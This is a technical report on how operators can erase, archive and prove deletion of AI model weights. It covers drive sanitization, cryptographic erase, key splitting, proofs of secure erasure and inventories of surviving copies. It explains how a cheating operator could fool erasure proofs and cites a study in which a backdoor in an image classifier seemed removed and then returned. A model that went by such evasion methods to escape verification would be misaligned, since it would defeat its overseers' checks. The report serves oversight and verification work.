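Clearing is a poor choice for weights on flash because it does not reach the spare area. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, up to 39 in some procedures, because the extra passes add very little protection. Destruction has become harder as drives have become denser. According to SNIA, a two-millimetre square of disk platter can hold a large amount of recoverable data, so the current industry standard accepts melting and incineration but no longer shredding. That rule is sensible for passwords or medical records but stricter than necessary for weights, because one small fragment of a model is almost useless.

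The 2014 version included detailed instructions for particular kinds of device. In the new version, NIST asks organisations to run a sanitization programme, with a policy, named people in charge, tracking of storage devices and records of what staff did to each. For techniques, NIST mostly refers readers to IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE, or to specifications from the National Security Agency. Cryptographic erase is the only technique the new version still covers in detail. SNIA says that the specification for NVMe, the usual connection for fast solid-state drives, also relies on IEEE 2883 for its purge requirements, and that a companion standard for cloud storage is in development. Model developers that rent storage need the cloud standard because they cannot send commands to the physical drives.

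An organisation-wide programme should help with forgotten copies that a list of techniques would miss. However, the draft "presumes that organizations can correctly identify" where their information is and does not cover how to find it. An operator can therefore follow the guidance in full and still leave copies out of its declaration.

The draft distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the operation finished properly, based on whether the tool reported success and whether there were errors. Validation determines whether the data are gone to an acceptable standard, and ends with a decision to accept the result or try something stronger. Degaussing a solid-state drive passes verification if the machine completes its cycle, but it should fail validation because a magnetic field does not erase flash memory.

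Neither check necessarily involves reading the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider elaborate sampling of the contents unnecessary after a clear or purge unless the organisation requires it, and BitRaser, which sells erasure software, reports that the final text keeps this position. The drive that falsely reported success in 2011 could therefore have passed both checks if its owner had no reason to doubt the maker. Skipping the sampling is reasonable for a company disposing of thousands of drives from reputable suppliers, but a verifier who does not trust the operator should write a sampling requirement into the agreement. The agreement also needs to define "verification", because others in the industry use the word to mean reading the drive, as in a presentation at FMS (2025).

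After sanitizing a device, staff should complete a certificate. The draft's list of contents includes the device's maker, model, serial number and type, where it came from and where it is going, the sanitization method and technique, the tool and its version, and how staff checked the result. The people who performed the checks sign the certificate and give their names, positions and contact details, with the date and place. Recording where backups are is optional, but an agreement to retire a model should make it compulsory.

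A certificate identifies a drive but not the data it held. A hundred certificates may be good evidence that somebody sanitized a hundred drives, but a verifier also needs a record showing that these drives held the model. Chandramouli and Hibbard add that if an organisation loses track of devices before they reach the sanitization site, its certificates cannot show whether it is sanitizing all of them.

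### How many sectors to read

A verifier who does read a drive back can often get a strong result from a small sample. Suppose that the operator has overwritten a drive with zeros, but a fraction f of its sectors, the small units in which a computer reads a drive, still holds old data. The verifier reads n sectors chosen at random. Each read misses the old data with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them miss is

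(1 − f)^n.

For a 99% chance of finding something, this must be no more than 0.01, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f).

If f is 0.0001, or one sector in ten thousand, n is about 46,000. A hard disk that performs a hundred random reads a second can read that many sectors in less than eight minutes, and a solid-state drive can do so in a few seconds. n does not depend on the size of the drive or on whether the old data are clustered or scattered, as long as the verifier picks the sectors at random and the operator cannot predict them.

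On a one-terabyte drive, f = 0.0001 corresponds to 100 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the example model. A verifier who only wants to rule out a complete copy needs far fewer reads. On a 100-terabyte storage system, the whole model would occupy 1% of the sectors, and 459 reads would find it with 99% probability.

Industry practice is stricter than this. According to the slides on IEEE 2883 at FMS (2024), verifiers should sample at least 5% of the addressable space after a clear, and preferably read all of it after a purge. For a one-terabyte drive with 4,096-byte sectors, 5% means about 12 million reads. A random sample of that size has a 99% chance of including at least one leftover sector when only 90 remain, which together hold less than 400 kilobytes. That makes sense for a drive full of customer records, where one leftover page could matter.

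The formula assumes that a read shows what is physically on the drive, and on flash it may not. On the one drive that kept 1% of its data after twenty passes, 459 random reads directly from the chips would probably have exposed the remaining data, but no number of reads through the normal connection would have, because the computer had no addresses for the pages that held it. Many drives also drop their address table after a block erase and then return zeros without reading the flash, so a verifier must instruct the drive in advance to keep its addresses. SNIA (2023) described an addition to the NVMe specification, then in preparation, to deal with problems of reading back sanitized drives.

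A clean sample therefore shows only that the addresses the verifier could reach on this drive almost certainly hold at most a small amount of old data. For the hidden areas, the verifier must trust the drive maker or take some drives apart. If the operator may have altered the firmware, even this conclusion is in doubt, and the verifier needs a protocol designed for devices that may return false data.

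### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erase leaves the data in place and makes them unreadable. It works only if the operator prepares for it before storing the model. For the example model, the arrangement could look like this:

1. The developer's software generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it before writing them to a drive.
2. A separate system, the key store, holds a second key called the wrapping key. It encrypts the data key with the wrapping key, and the software saves this "wrapped" data key beside the encrypted weights.
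3. To run the model, a server sends the wrapped key to the key store. The key store checks that the server has permission, unwraps the data key and returns it. The server then decrypts the weights into its accelerators' memory.
4. Administrators keep backups of the wrapping key, because losing it would mean losing the model.
5. To erase the model, they destroy the wrapping key and all its backups, and remove the data key from every server that received it.

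The encrypted terabyte is still on the drives after step 5, but reading it would require guessing a key with about 10^77 possible values or breaking the cipher. The operator only has to destroy a few 32-byte keys. Many drives do something similar internally, encrypting everything they store with their own key and erasing that key on command in a second or less. Chandramouli and Hibbard note in the draft that cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to purge data from rented cloud storage.

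An older US government definition of cryptographic erase covered only the key that directly encrypts the data. The final revision, as given in NIST's *CE* glossary entry, covers "one or more keys providing confidentiality protections", so destroying a wrapping key, which encrypts other keys, also counts. Operators who plan to do this should give each model its own wrapping key, because destroying a shared one would also erase every other model it protected.

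Cryptographic erase depends on three conditions. The first is that the weights were encrypted from the start. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out the method if an operator stored sensitive data before turning on encryption, or does not know whether it did, because unencrypted remnants may survive in the flash memory. The second is that the operator made no readable copy elsewhere. This is difficult with a model in daily use, because a server may save decrypted weights on a local drive to restart faster, or an engineer may export them to make a compressed version.

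Finally, the operator must destroy every copy of the keys, including those in backups and those deposited with third parties. Destroying the wrapping key achieves nothing if one server still has the data key. Errors inside a drive can also leave a key intact. The July draft includes a sample statement from a drive maker about a hypothetical drive. If that drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. Buyers should ask what happens when the rewrite fails.

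Cryptographic erase is also unusually hard to check from outside. Properly encrypted data look like random noise whether or not the key still exists, so sampling the drive can't show whether the key is gone. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2011 that even taking a drive apart would not show this. They proposed destroying the key first and then erasing every flash block, a method that Wei and Swanson (2012) presented as "Scramble and Finally Erase" in *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*. An examiner could then open the drive and confirm that the blocks were blank. This combination seems the best choice for a dangerous model, because it takes little extra time and leaves no encrypted copy for a leaked key to open.

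The great advantage of cryptographic erase over every other method is that it reaches copies nobody listed. Destroying the last copy of the key makes even a forgotten encrypted backup in another building useless. If every copy of the weights was encrypted, the verifier does not have to establish that the operator declared them all, but must still establish that it declared every copy of the keys.

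Whether this helps depends on how the operator handled the keys. A 256-bit key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 characters, so a dishonest employee can hide it even more easily than a portable drive. But staff have many ordinary reasons to copy weights and almost none to copy a key by hand. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, can generate a wrapping key and prevent it from being exported. If the operator used one from the beginning, and the settings and backup records confirm this, a verifier who watches the administrators destroy the key has good evidence that no copy survives. If the key was ever stored in an ordinary file, the verifier has to trust the operator that no one kept a copy.

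### Locking an archive

An operator that wants to archive a model can use the same arrangement and stop before step 5. The weights stay encrypted, and the archive's security depends on who can get the key. A company that has promised to preserve its models can keep the weights this way without leaving them available to every administrator.

The operator can divide the key so that no single person or organisation can open the archive. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The operator picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. It gives one holder the point (1, 11), another the point (2, 15) and a third the point (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a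 single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, which makes this exactly true. To require three holders instead of two, the operator uses a parabola, and requiring more holders takes a curve of higher degree.

If there are n holders and any k of them can recover the key, then destroying n − k + 1 shares makes it unrecoverable. The choice of k therefore decides both how hard it is to open the archive and how hard it is to erase it. With five holders, the options are:

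| Holders needed to open the archive | Holders who can erase it by destroying their shares | Shares that can be lost safely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring four of five key shares to decrypt the archive may be a good choice for a model that might be dangerous. The operator, an auditor, a regulator and two independent institutions could each hold a share, and any two of them could make the archive permanently unreadable by destroying their shares, without the operator's consent. However, two careless holders could also do this by accident, which would worry anyone who wants the model preserved. Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise when both concerns are serious.

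Splitting the key protects the archive only if nobody kept the whole key. Whoever generated the key could have saved a copy before splitting it, so the holders should generate their shares jointly or watch a security module generate them. Even then, the verifier can conclude only that nobody can open the archived file unless enough holders co-operate, and other copies of the file may exist.

The key will be exposed again if the holders agree to open the archive, for example so that researchers can study the old model. To limit this risk, they can release the key only to approved hardware. Some processors can produce a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the chip and contains a hash of the software it has loaded. The key store compares the report with a list of permitted configurations. If the report matches one, the key store encrypts the data key so that only that machine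 can read it. The permitted software might let researchers query the model but have no function for exporting weights.

This gives a verifier evidence about where the archived model can run and with what software. The evidence depends on the chip maker's signing keys, the chip's resistance to physical attack and the approved program having no flaws. A rival state would probably not accept the evidence if the other side made the chips, but a company's own auditor might reasonably accept it.

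The key store can also log every request, with the time, the machine, the people who approved it and the result. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that altering or removing an entry breaks the chain. An outside party that keeps a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. Without that copy, the operator could rebuild the whole log undetected.

A complete log with no requests for a year is good evidence that nobody obtained the data key through the key store that year. It is weaker evidence that nobody ran the model, because a server that received the key in an earlier year may have kept it and could use it without a new request. The permitted software should therefore delete the key at the end of each session. Each time somebody opens the archive, the operator should also encrypt it under a new key and destroy the old encrypted file.

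## Proving erasure to an outsider

Reading back a drive shows little if the operator may have altered the drive's firmware. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier instead fills the device's memory with new data that the device cannot predict or compress, then tests whether the device still has all of it. A device that passes has no room left for the old data.

### Filling the memory with random bits

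Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed such a protocol for small wireless sensors that might carry malware. The sensor needs a short program in read-only memory, which malware cannot change. The rest of its memory holds n bits, and the verifier knows n. The basic version works like this:

1. The verifier generates n random bits and sends them to the device.
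2. The read-only program writes each bit to the next location in memory, replacing whatever was there, until the memory is full.
3. Once the last bit has arrived, the device reads out its memory and sends everything back.
4. The verifier compares the reply with what it sent. If they match, it loads new software onto the device.

If malware tries to keep one kilobyte of old data, it has to discard 8,192 of the random bits and guess them in step 3, with a 1 in 2^8192 chance of getting them all right. Extra computing power does not help, because the discarded bits are random and can't be calculated from the rest. The device must not reply before it has received everything, or it could send each bit straight back and store nothing.

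Sending back all the random data is slow over a sensor's radio, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a message authentication code, a short digest that depends on a key as well as the data. The last 128 or more random bits serve as the key, so the device must store all the earlier bits before it can start the calculation. An ordinary hash would be insecure because the device could compute it as the bits arrived, keeping only a small running result and discarding the data.

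Perito and Tsudik tested this on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the digest took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm. To save time, the verifier can request a digest of a random tenth of the memory. If 1% of the blocks hold something other than the random data, they report a 99.94% chance of detection, although their formula gives about 99.4%.

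The argument works only if the verifier is right about the size of the memory. Perito and Tsudik assume that the operator has not modified the hardware, and note that no purely software-based check can succeed on modified hardware. A hidden memory chip could hold the weights while the visible memory passed every test. A company's auditor could reasonably rule this out by opening a few machines, but a rival state's inspectors would need to examine the hardware much more thoroughly.

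### Letting the device compute the fill

Later protocols replace the long message with a short random seed, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory. The computation must be too slow for the device to repeat on demand. Otherwise it could keep its old data, store the seed instead of the new data, and compute each answer when the verifier asks.

The usual approach gives each memory location a label, computed by hashing the location's number together with the labels of certain earlier locations. If each label depended only on the one before, a cheater could store every hundredth label and recover any other with at most 99 hashes. Designers therefore connect the locations in a more complicated pattern called a depth-robust graph. If the device is supposed to store m labels and a cheater keeps only k, at least m − k of them will each take a long sequence of hashes to recompute,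 whichever k the cheater kept. Each hash needs the result of an earlier one, so adding processors does not speed up recomputing a label.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces how these designs developed. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published one in 2011 that needs only a seed, but its computation grows with the square of the memory size. In 2014 Karvelas and Kiayias reduced this to nearly proportional growth, but their proof guarantees only that the device has overwritten 1/32 of its memory. On a server with 1,128 gigabytes of accelerator memory, that would be about 35 gigabytes, so the rest could still hold the one-terabyte example model.

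### Outside help and the speed of replies

All of these protocols assume isolation, meaning that the device communicates only with the verifier while the protocol runs. Without isolation, the device can easily pass without erasing anything. It forwards the random data or the seed to an accomplice's computer, which stores or computes the fill and sends back the right answers.

Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the sensor's radio so that only the verifier could communicate with it. In a data centre, staff would have to unplug every network cable except the verifier's, and somebody the verifier trusts would have to watch. If the verifier tests several devices at once with the same data and key, a cheating device can overhear an honest neighbour's digest and repeat it, so Perito and Tsudik give each device its own key.

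Trujillo-Rasua, in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), questioned whether isolation was necessary and proposed timing the replies instead. That design did not include a limit on how much old data a cheater could keep. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, found that a device could also adapt to earlier questions by discarding parts of the fill that later questions could no longer reach. Their own protocols avoid this by choosing each question independently:

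1. The device fills its memory, either with random data from the verifier or with labels computed from a seed. Nobody times this phase.
2. The verifier names a random location and starts a clock. The device looks up the block stored there and returns it.
3. The verifier repeats step 2 many times and accepts only if every answer is correct and arrives before the deadline.

The accomplice may have unlimited memory and computing power, and may exchange messages with the device before every question. The only restriction is that the accomplice is too far away to receive a question and return the answer before the deadline. For the computed fill, the deadline must also be too short for the device to recompute a missing label.

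The odds are the same as when a verifier samples the sectors of a drive. If a fraction f of the memory holds something other than the fill, the device passes r random questions with probability of about (1 − f)^r. Bursuc and colleagues prove a bound of this form, plus a very small term for lucky guesses. In their example, a cheater hides 6 kilobytes on a device with 100 kilobytes of memory. Since 0.94^112 is just under 0.001, the verifier needs 112 questions to reduce the cheater's chance of passing to one in a thousand. To detect a hidden 1% with the same confidence, the verifier needs 688 questions.

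### Tests on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the simple chips that control household appliances and sensors. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The two slower chips, the F5529 and FR5994, each erased 2 kilobytes, and the faster CC2652 erased up to 8. Most of the computed fills depend heavily on hashing speed, so the team tried up to six hash implementations on each chip. The table gives the best total times for five of the protocols.

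| How the memory is filled and checked | Share the device must overwrite | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, then a digest (2010) | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Random data, then 71 timed questions (2024) | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Computed fill (2011) | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Computed fill (2014) | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
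| Computed fill, then 71 timed questions (2024) | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

No protocol was fastest on every chip. Sending random data worked well on the slow processors, but on the CC2652 the Bluetooth connection was the bottleneck. The 2011 protocol did surprisingly well because its running time grows with the square of the memory size, which hardly matters at 8 kilobytes. It would matter a great deal on a server with over a hundred million times as much memory.

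These experiments are better evidence of speed than of security. The team erased a reserved block, less than 2% of each chip's memory, because erasing much more risked overwriting data the running program needed. The timed questions were also slow. On the CC2652, the 71 questions in the last row took about 6.6 seconds, or roughly 90 milliseconds each. An accomplice in another country could answer over the internet in that time, so a real deployment would need a much faster link than the test used.

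### Filling an AI server

A server with eight accelerators of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of accelerator memory, just enough to run the example model. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, the verifier could fill it in

1,128 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 100 gigabits per second ≈ 90 seconds.

If the server also has 30 terabytes of solid-state drives, these would take

30,000 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes.

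Very few questions are enough to detect a complete copy of the model. A cheater who kept all 1,000 gigabytes of weights in accelerator memory would have space for only 128 gigabytes of the fill, or about 11%. The cheater's chance of answering four random questions correctly would be less than one in 5,000.

Forty minutes is a minimum, because drives may not be able to write that fast. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post on experiments by Amodo Design, describes filling a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The drive slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged 160 mebibytes per second over the whole terabyte. At that speed, writing 30 terabytes would take about two days one drive at a time, or around six hours on eight drives in parallel. Newer drives are probably faster, but writing to them is still likely to take most of the total time.

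The same post reports the most relevant tests of proofs of erasure on AI hardware. The experimenters first used the method of Bursuc and colleagues on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory, as well as an attached drive. They then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators. They chose a computed fill because they were planning for a whole rack with about 500 terabytes to erase, and sending that much data over a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take two to three hours.

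Computing the fill was also slow. A single graph covering 130 gibibytes requires over 2,000 temporary labels for every label the device finally stores, and would have taken the server's processor about 61 hours. The team cut this time by dividing the memory among many smaller graphs, each just deep enough that a cheater could not recompute a label within their deadline of one millisecond. The processor could compute 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so they used graphs in which recomputing a label takes at least 65,536 hashes. From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or over 24 hours including 15 terabytes of drives. For a single server with a fast connection, sending random data therefore looks like the better method.

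A one-millisecond deadline also does little to stop a server from getting help from others in the same data centre. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and network switches add only microseconds, so a neighbouring server could supply an answer in time. The same problem arises when an operator erases machines one after another, because it can move the weights to a machine that has already passed. samdorey proposes wiping everything at once. The verifier could instead disconnect each server from the others, but would then have to keep each one disconnected, or watch its connections, until the last server had passed.

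### Memory that the fill does not reach

Even on an honest server, the erasure program cannot simply write to every memory location, because the operating system assigns it virtual addresses, decides which physical memory they correspond to, and may move some of the data to a drive. The Amodo team therefore had to build its program into the core of a stripped-down operating system. That system, its drivers and the erasure program still occupy some memory. samdorey expects to reduce the unerased part to less than one gibibyte in total.

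A gibibyte holds about 0.1% of the example model, far too little to run it, but has room for more than 30 million 32-byte encryption keys. A proof of erasure is therefore good evidence that the weights are gone from a memory, but almost no evidence that their key is gone. If an encrypted copy of the weights survives elsewhere, the operator may need only the key to recover them.

The spare flash in solid-state drives is a much bigger gap. Wei and colleagues found spare flash equal to 6% to 25% of a drive's capacity, so 30 terabytes of drives would have 1.8 to 7.5 terabytes of it, enough for at least one complete copy of the example model. Altered firmware could keep the weights there while storing and returning every random block correctly. The verifier would have to know the true capacity of the flash chips and use firmware that makes all of it available, or remove and destroy the drives.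 For a dangerous model, destroying the drives seems simpler, since it also eliminates the slowest part of the procedure.

Network cards, management processors and switches have their own memory, and samdorey lists switches as an unsolved problem. Most of these memories are too small to hold a large model on their own, but a verifier should add up their capacities before ignoring them.

Bursuc and colleagues also distinguish their protocols from data-erasure tools, which aim to defeat laboratory recovery. A proof of secure erasure shows that a device has stored new data, but a laboratory might still recover traces of the old data from the storage medium. This matters little for accelerator memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The operator should still follow a sanitization standard for drives.

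### One memory at one time

A successful proof shows that a particular memory of known size held the verifier's data, and almost nothing else, at the time of the test. The operator could still have copied the weights to another building before the test and could copy them back afterward.

If a verifier wipes a server and then monitors every connection to it, the operator can restore the example model only by moving a terabyte of data through a monitored connection or by physically bringing in new storage. This could be useful when an operator reassigns old machines to declared work, because the memory's contents are known when that work begins.

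For hardware that is supposed to be idle, the verifier can leave the random data in place and query it repeatedly. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested this with 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 accelerator, sending queries at random intervals of up to two minutes. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the server's ordinary memory. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip pushed out part of the data and caused a visible delay. The team did not measure how often the test gives a wrong result, and describes the method as statistical evidence, not cryptographic proof. A small model could run in the remaining 20 gigabytes.

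No protocol can show that every copy of a model is gone. An operator could copy the weights to a drive, lock the drive in a safe and then follow the protocol exactly as an honest operator would. The verifier would receive the same messages from both operators, so it would have to accept both or reject both. Better cryptography does not help, because the copy in the safe plays no part in the protocol.

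Quantum certified deletion avoids this for data that the holder has only ever had in quantum form. In a typical scheme, the sender encodes the data in particles such as photons and mixes in check particles, without telling the recipient which are which. To delete the data, the recipient measures every particle in a prescribed way and returns the results. The sender can predict the results for the check particles, while the measurement destroys the information in the rest. The recipient cannot copy the particles first, and skipping measurements would probably make some check results wrong. The guarantee ends once anyone converts the data to ordinary bits, so it cannot cover a model that has already run on today's chips.

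### Removing training data from a model

Instead of deleting a model, an operator may offer to remove certain people's data from it and keep using it. This is called machine unlearning. Proving it is a different problem from proving erasure because it concerns what the weights still contain from particular training data, rather than what a device stores.

The most reliable way to make a model forget data is to retrain it without that data, but this is expensive, so developers look for shortcuts. They usually test these shortcuts by checking the model's outputs, for example whether it can still recognise a person it was supposed to forget. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that such tests cannot establish whether a model has forgotten. For any model that appears to have forgotten, they can construct another that gives the same output for every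 input but still contains everything the original model had learned before unlearning. They place the original's internal features beside the new model's and connect them to the output with weights of zero, so the features have no effect on the answers but can be read by anyone who opens the model.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. They trained an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it give an attacker's chosen answer. Editing one layer reduced the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, so the backdoor appeared mostly gone from the model's outputs. It came back after one to ten further training steps.

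Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved exact removal for a special kind of model. People design its internal features in advance, and a formula calculates the remaining weights from sums over the training data. Removing a person's data mainly requires subtracting that person's contribution from the sums and rechecking a few choices that might change. The result matched full retraining in all 2,400 removal requests they tested. But the version without pretrained parts classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard ten-category test, and nobody trains large language models this way.

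A regulator who accepts unlearning in place of deletion should ask for evidence of how the operator produced the new weights, such as records of retraining without the disputed data. The operator must still erase the old checkpoint. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even after an exact removal, someone with both the old and new models could usually tell which records the operator had removed.

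## Where copies survive and how a retired model returns to service

An operator can erase only the copies of a model that it knows about. A large model has many copies, some on machines that belong to other companies, and one forgotten copy is enough to return the model to service months after its retirement.

### From the first checkpoint to the last server

The first copies appear during training. A training checkpoint of the example model is much larger than the 1-terabyte file that answers customers. For each parameter, training software commonly keeps a more precise copy and two running averages that guide the next adjustment. If each of those three numbers takes 4 bytes and the working weight takes 2, the checkpoint comes to

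500 billion parameters × 14 bytes = 7 terabytes.

Anyone who holds this file can easily extract the ordinary weights from it. Suppose the developer keeps ten such checkpoints. Large storage systems often write each file to three drives so that no data is lost if one fails, which would make thirty physical copies before any customer has used the model.

Releasing the model creates more copies. Servers often keep the weights on local drives to restart quickly, so a service with 100 pairs of servers may hold another 100 complete copies. Administrators also take snapshots, which preserve the state of a storage volume at one moment, including files that are later deleted. Backups may go to tape in another building. Some organisations lock their backups against deletion for a fixed period to protect them from criminals who destroy data for ransom. An operator cannot delete a locked backup early,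 but destroying its encryption key has the same effect.

Other copies leave the company. According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, RAND identified at least five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public services and installations on customers' premises. The table adds the remaining places a verifier might look. The lifetimes are approximate because contracts and storage settings can change them.

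| Where the copy is | Who controls it | How long it usually lasts | What evidence of removal a verifier can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The developer's research staff | Days for most, years for a few | Storage logs and erasure certificates |
| Replicas inside a storage system | The developer or its cloud provider | As long as the file, plus a delay for clean-up | The provider's statement; renters cannot inspect the drives |
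| Snapshots and offline backups | IT staff or a contractor | Weeks to years, on a fixed schedule | Expiry records, destroyed tapes or destroyed keys |
| Local drives of serving machines | The team that runs the service | Until someone rebuilds the machine | A wipe or a proof of erasure for each machine |
| Cloud partners | The partner | Until the partner's own shutdown date, or later | Failed requests for withdrawal; a certificate for deletion |
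| Customers' private installations | The customer | The length of the contract, and longer in backups | A sworn statement, or an audit if the contract allows one |
| Phones and other devices | The device's owner | The life of the device | Update records at best |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluator | The length of the test | Written confirmation |
| Stolen or published files | Anyone | Indefinitely | None |

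Some of these places will often hold no copy. Even at half a byte per parameter, the example model takes up 250 gigabytes, too much for most phones, so devices are more likely to hold smaller models derived from it. Evaluators often don't need a copy. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it did not distribute its proprietary and unreleased weights to anyone except Microsoft, and that outsiders used its most capable models through a remote connection. Evaluators who use a model this way have only transcripts to delete.

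### Published weights

Nobody can recall every copy of a model after its developer offers the weights for download. Hosting sites can take the model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But a determined user can still find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator from 2022, is a well-documented example. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train image generators, contained links to sexual abuse images of children. Stanford had also identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Stanford researcher David Thiel called for withdrawing models that could still produce abuse images. In August 2024 the American company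 Runway removed the older version from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, days after another researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Other users had already downloaded the model. One re-uploaded it to the same site as an archive, on a page titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, for "technical & accessibility reasons". Another account's mirror of Runway's deleted page was still online in August 2026. A third converted the weights into four variants for Apple devices, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. When the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum in July 2025 why the original address returned an error, the reply pointed to a repository with the same content.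 The takedown therefore made the model only slightly harder to find.

Announcing a model's removal in advance can prompt users to copy it elsewhere. In May 2025 the sharing site Civitai said it would ban models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, and gave uploaders a short notice period before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archiving effort and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by 10a Labs of models stripped of their safety training, found that compressed and mirrored copies persist whatever happens to the original. Notice periods don't create this risk when customers only send requests to a model, because they never hold the weights.

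Theft has the same result. RAND identifies one or possibly two such leaks of leading models, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. After a leak or publication, an operator can truthfully certify only that it has stopped distributing the model and erased its own copies. It could also publish the files' fingerprints so hosting sites can find exact re-uploads.

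### The case for keeping few copies

How hard it is to retire a model that has not escaped depends largely on how many copies exist. RAND's 2024 study of weight security, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, is about theft, but much of its advice is also useful to a verifier. Its main argument for keeping few copies is that a thief needs only the worst-protected one, so an organisation that guards its main store well can still lose the model from a researcher's server.

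The study describes five levels of security. At the second level, weights may be stored only on servers, not laptops, and must not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". RAND accepts that researchers may still make untracked copies inside the company's network, so the company must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. At the third level, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and customer service. Employees cannot make another copy, and they work with the weights through software that restricts what they can take out.

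One of RAND's suggested restrictions is especially useful for retirement. Researchers may run any code they like on a secure server, but its output cannot exceed 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. RAND warns that a thief might copy only 4 bits of each weight and still have a good model. For the example model, that would take

250 gigabytes ÷ 3.5 gigabytes per year ≈ 71 years.

Because part of a model may be enough, RAND advises assuming an effective size of at most a tenth of the real one. Copying a tenth of the model under the limit would still take 29 years. If the limit applied from the day training ended, a verifier can practically rule out an unlisted copy made through that connection, without relying on anyone's memory. The calculation does not cover copies taken by removing a drive or made before the limit took effect.

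These restrictions slow research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about whether output limits work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further, proposing purpose-built sites with one-way data links and fixed software, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An operator could accept such conditions more easily for an archived model than for one in daily use, because few people need the archived model. If the operator has promised to preserve the model, it should still keep two or three copies in separate buildings, since a fire could destroy the only one.

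### Building an inventory

An inventory works best if the developer starts it during training. The basic procedure has four parts:

1. Register each checkpoint as the training software saves it. The entry gives the file's fingerprint (normally a cryptographic hash), size, format, location and encryption key identifier, and names the model it came from.
2. Record every transfer. Each new copy gets its own entry with the sender, recipient, date and reason, and later the date and method of erasure.
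3. Scan all storage for files whose fingerprints appear in the register, then for any large file or group of files that nobody can explain.
4. Compare the register with the access logs. Copying a model means reading the whole file, so every complete read should match a known event.

Step 4 can reveal a copy on an unplugged drive, which the scan would miss. Suppose the logs show 412 complete reads of the example model in its last year. Server restarts explain 400 and scheduled backups explain 11. The remaining read came from a researcher's account at two in the morning. It may have been an ordinary experiment, but the verifier can now question the researcher and examine the machine used.

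RAND expects a log of which account accessed the weights and when, even at its lowest security level. At the second level, it expects staff to store records of sensitive activity in a system that lets them add entries but not edit them. The log for one file doesn't record reads of a copy elsewhere, so every copy in the register needs its own log. Because a thief could read the file in pieces over several weeks, the comparison should also add up partial reads by the same account.

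Encrypting the same weights under two different keys produces two files with unrelated fingerprints, so the register needs the fingerprint of each encrypted file as well as that of the weights inside. If an encrypted file is not in the register, the scanner can use little besides the file's size and owner to identify it.

An internal auditor can be fairly confident in conclusions about the company's own systems if the register began before training ended. A regulator can too, if an outside party has held copies of the logs all along. A rival state would have to assume that the operator could keep a second set of storage systems out of the register.

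### Why an exact search misses copies

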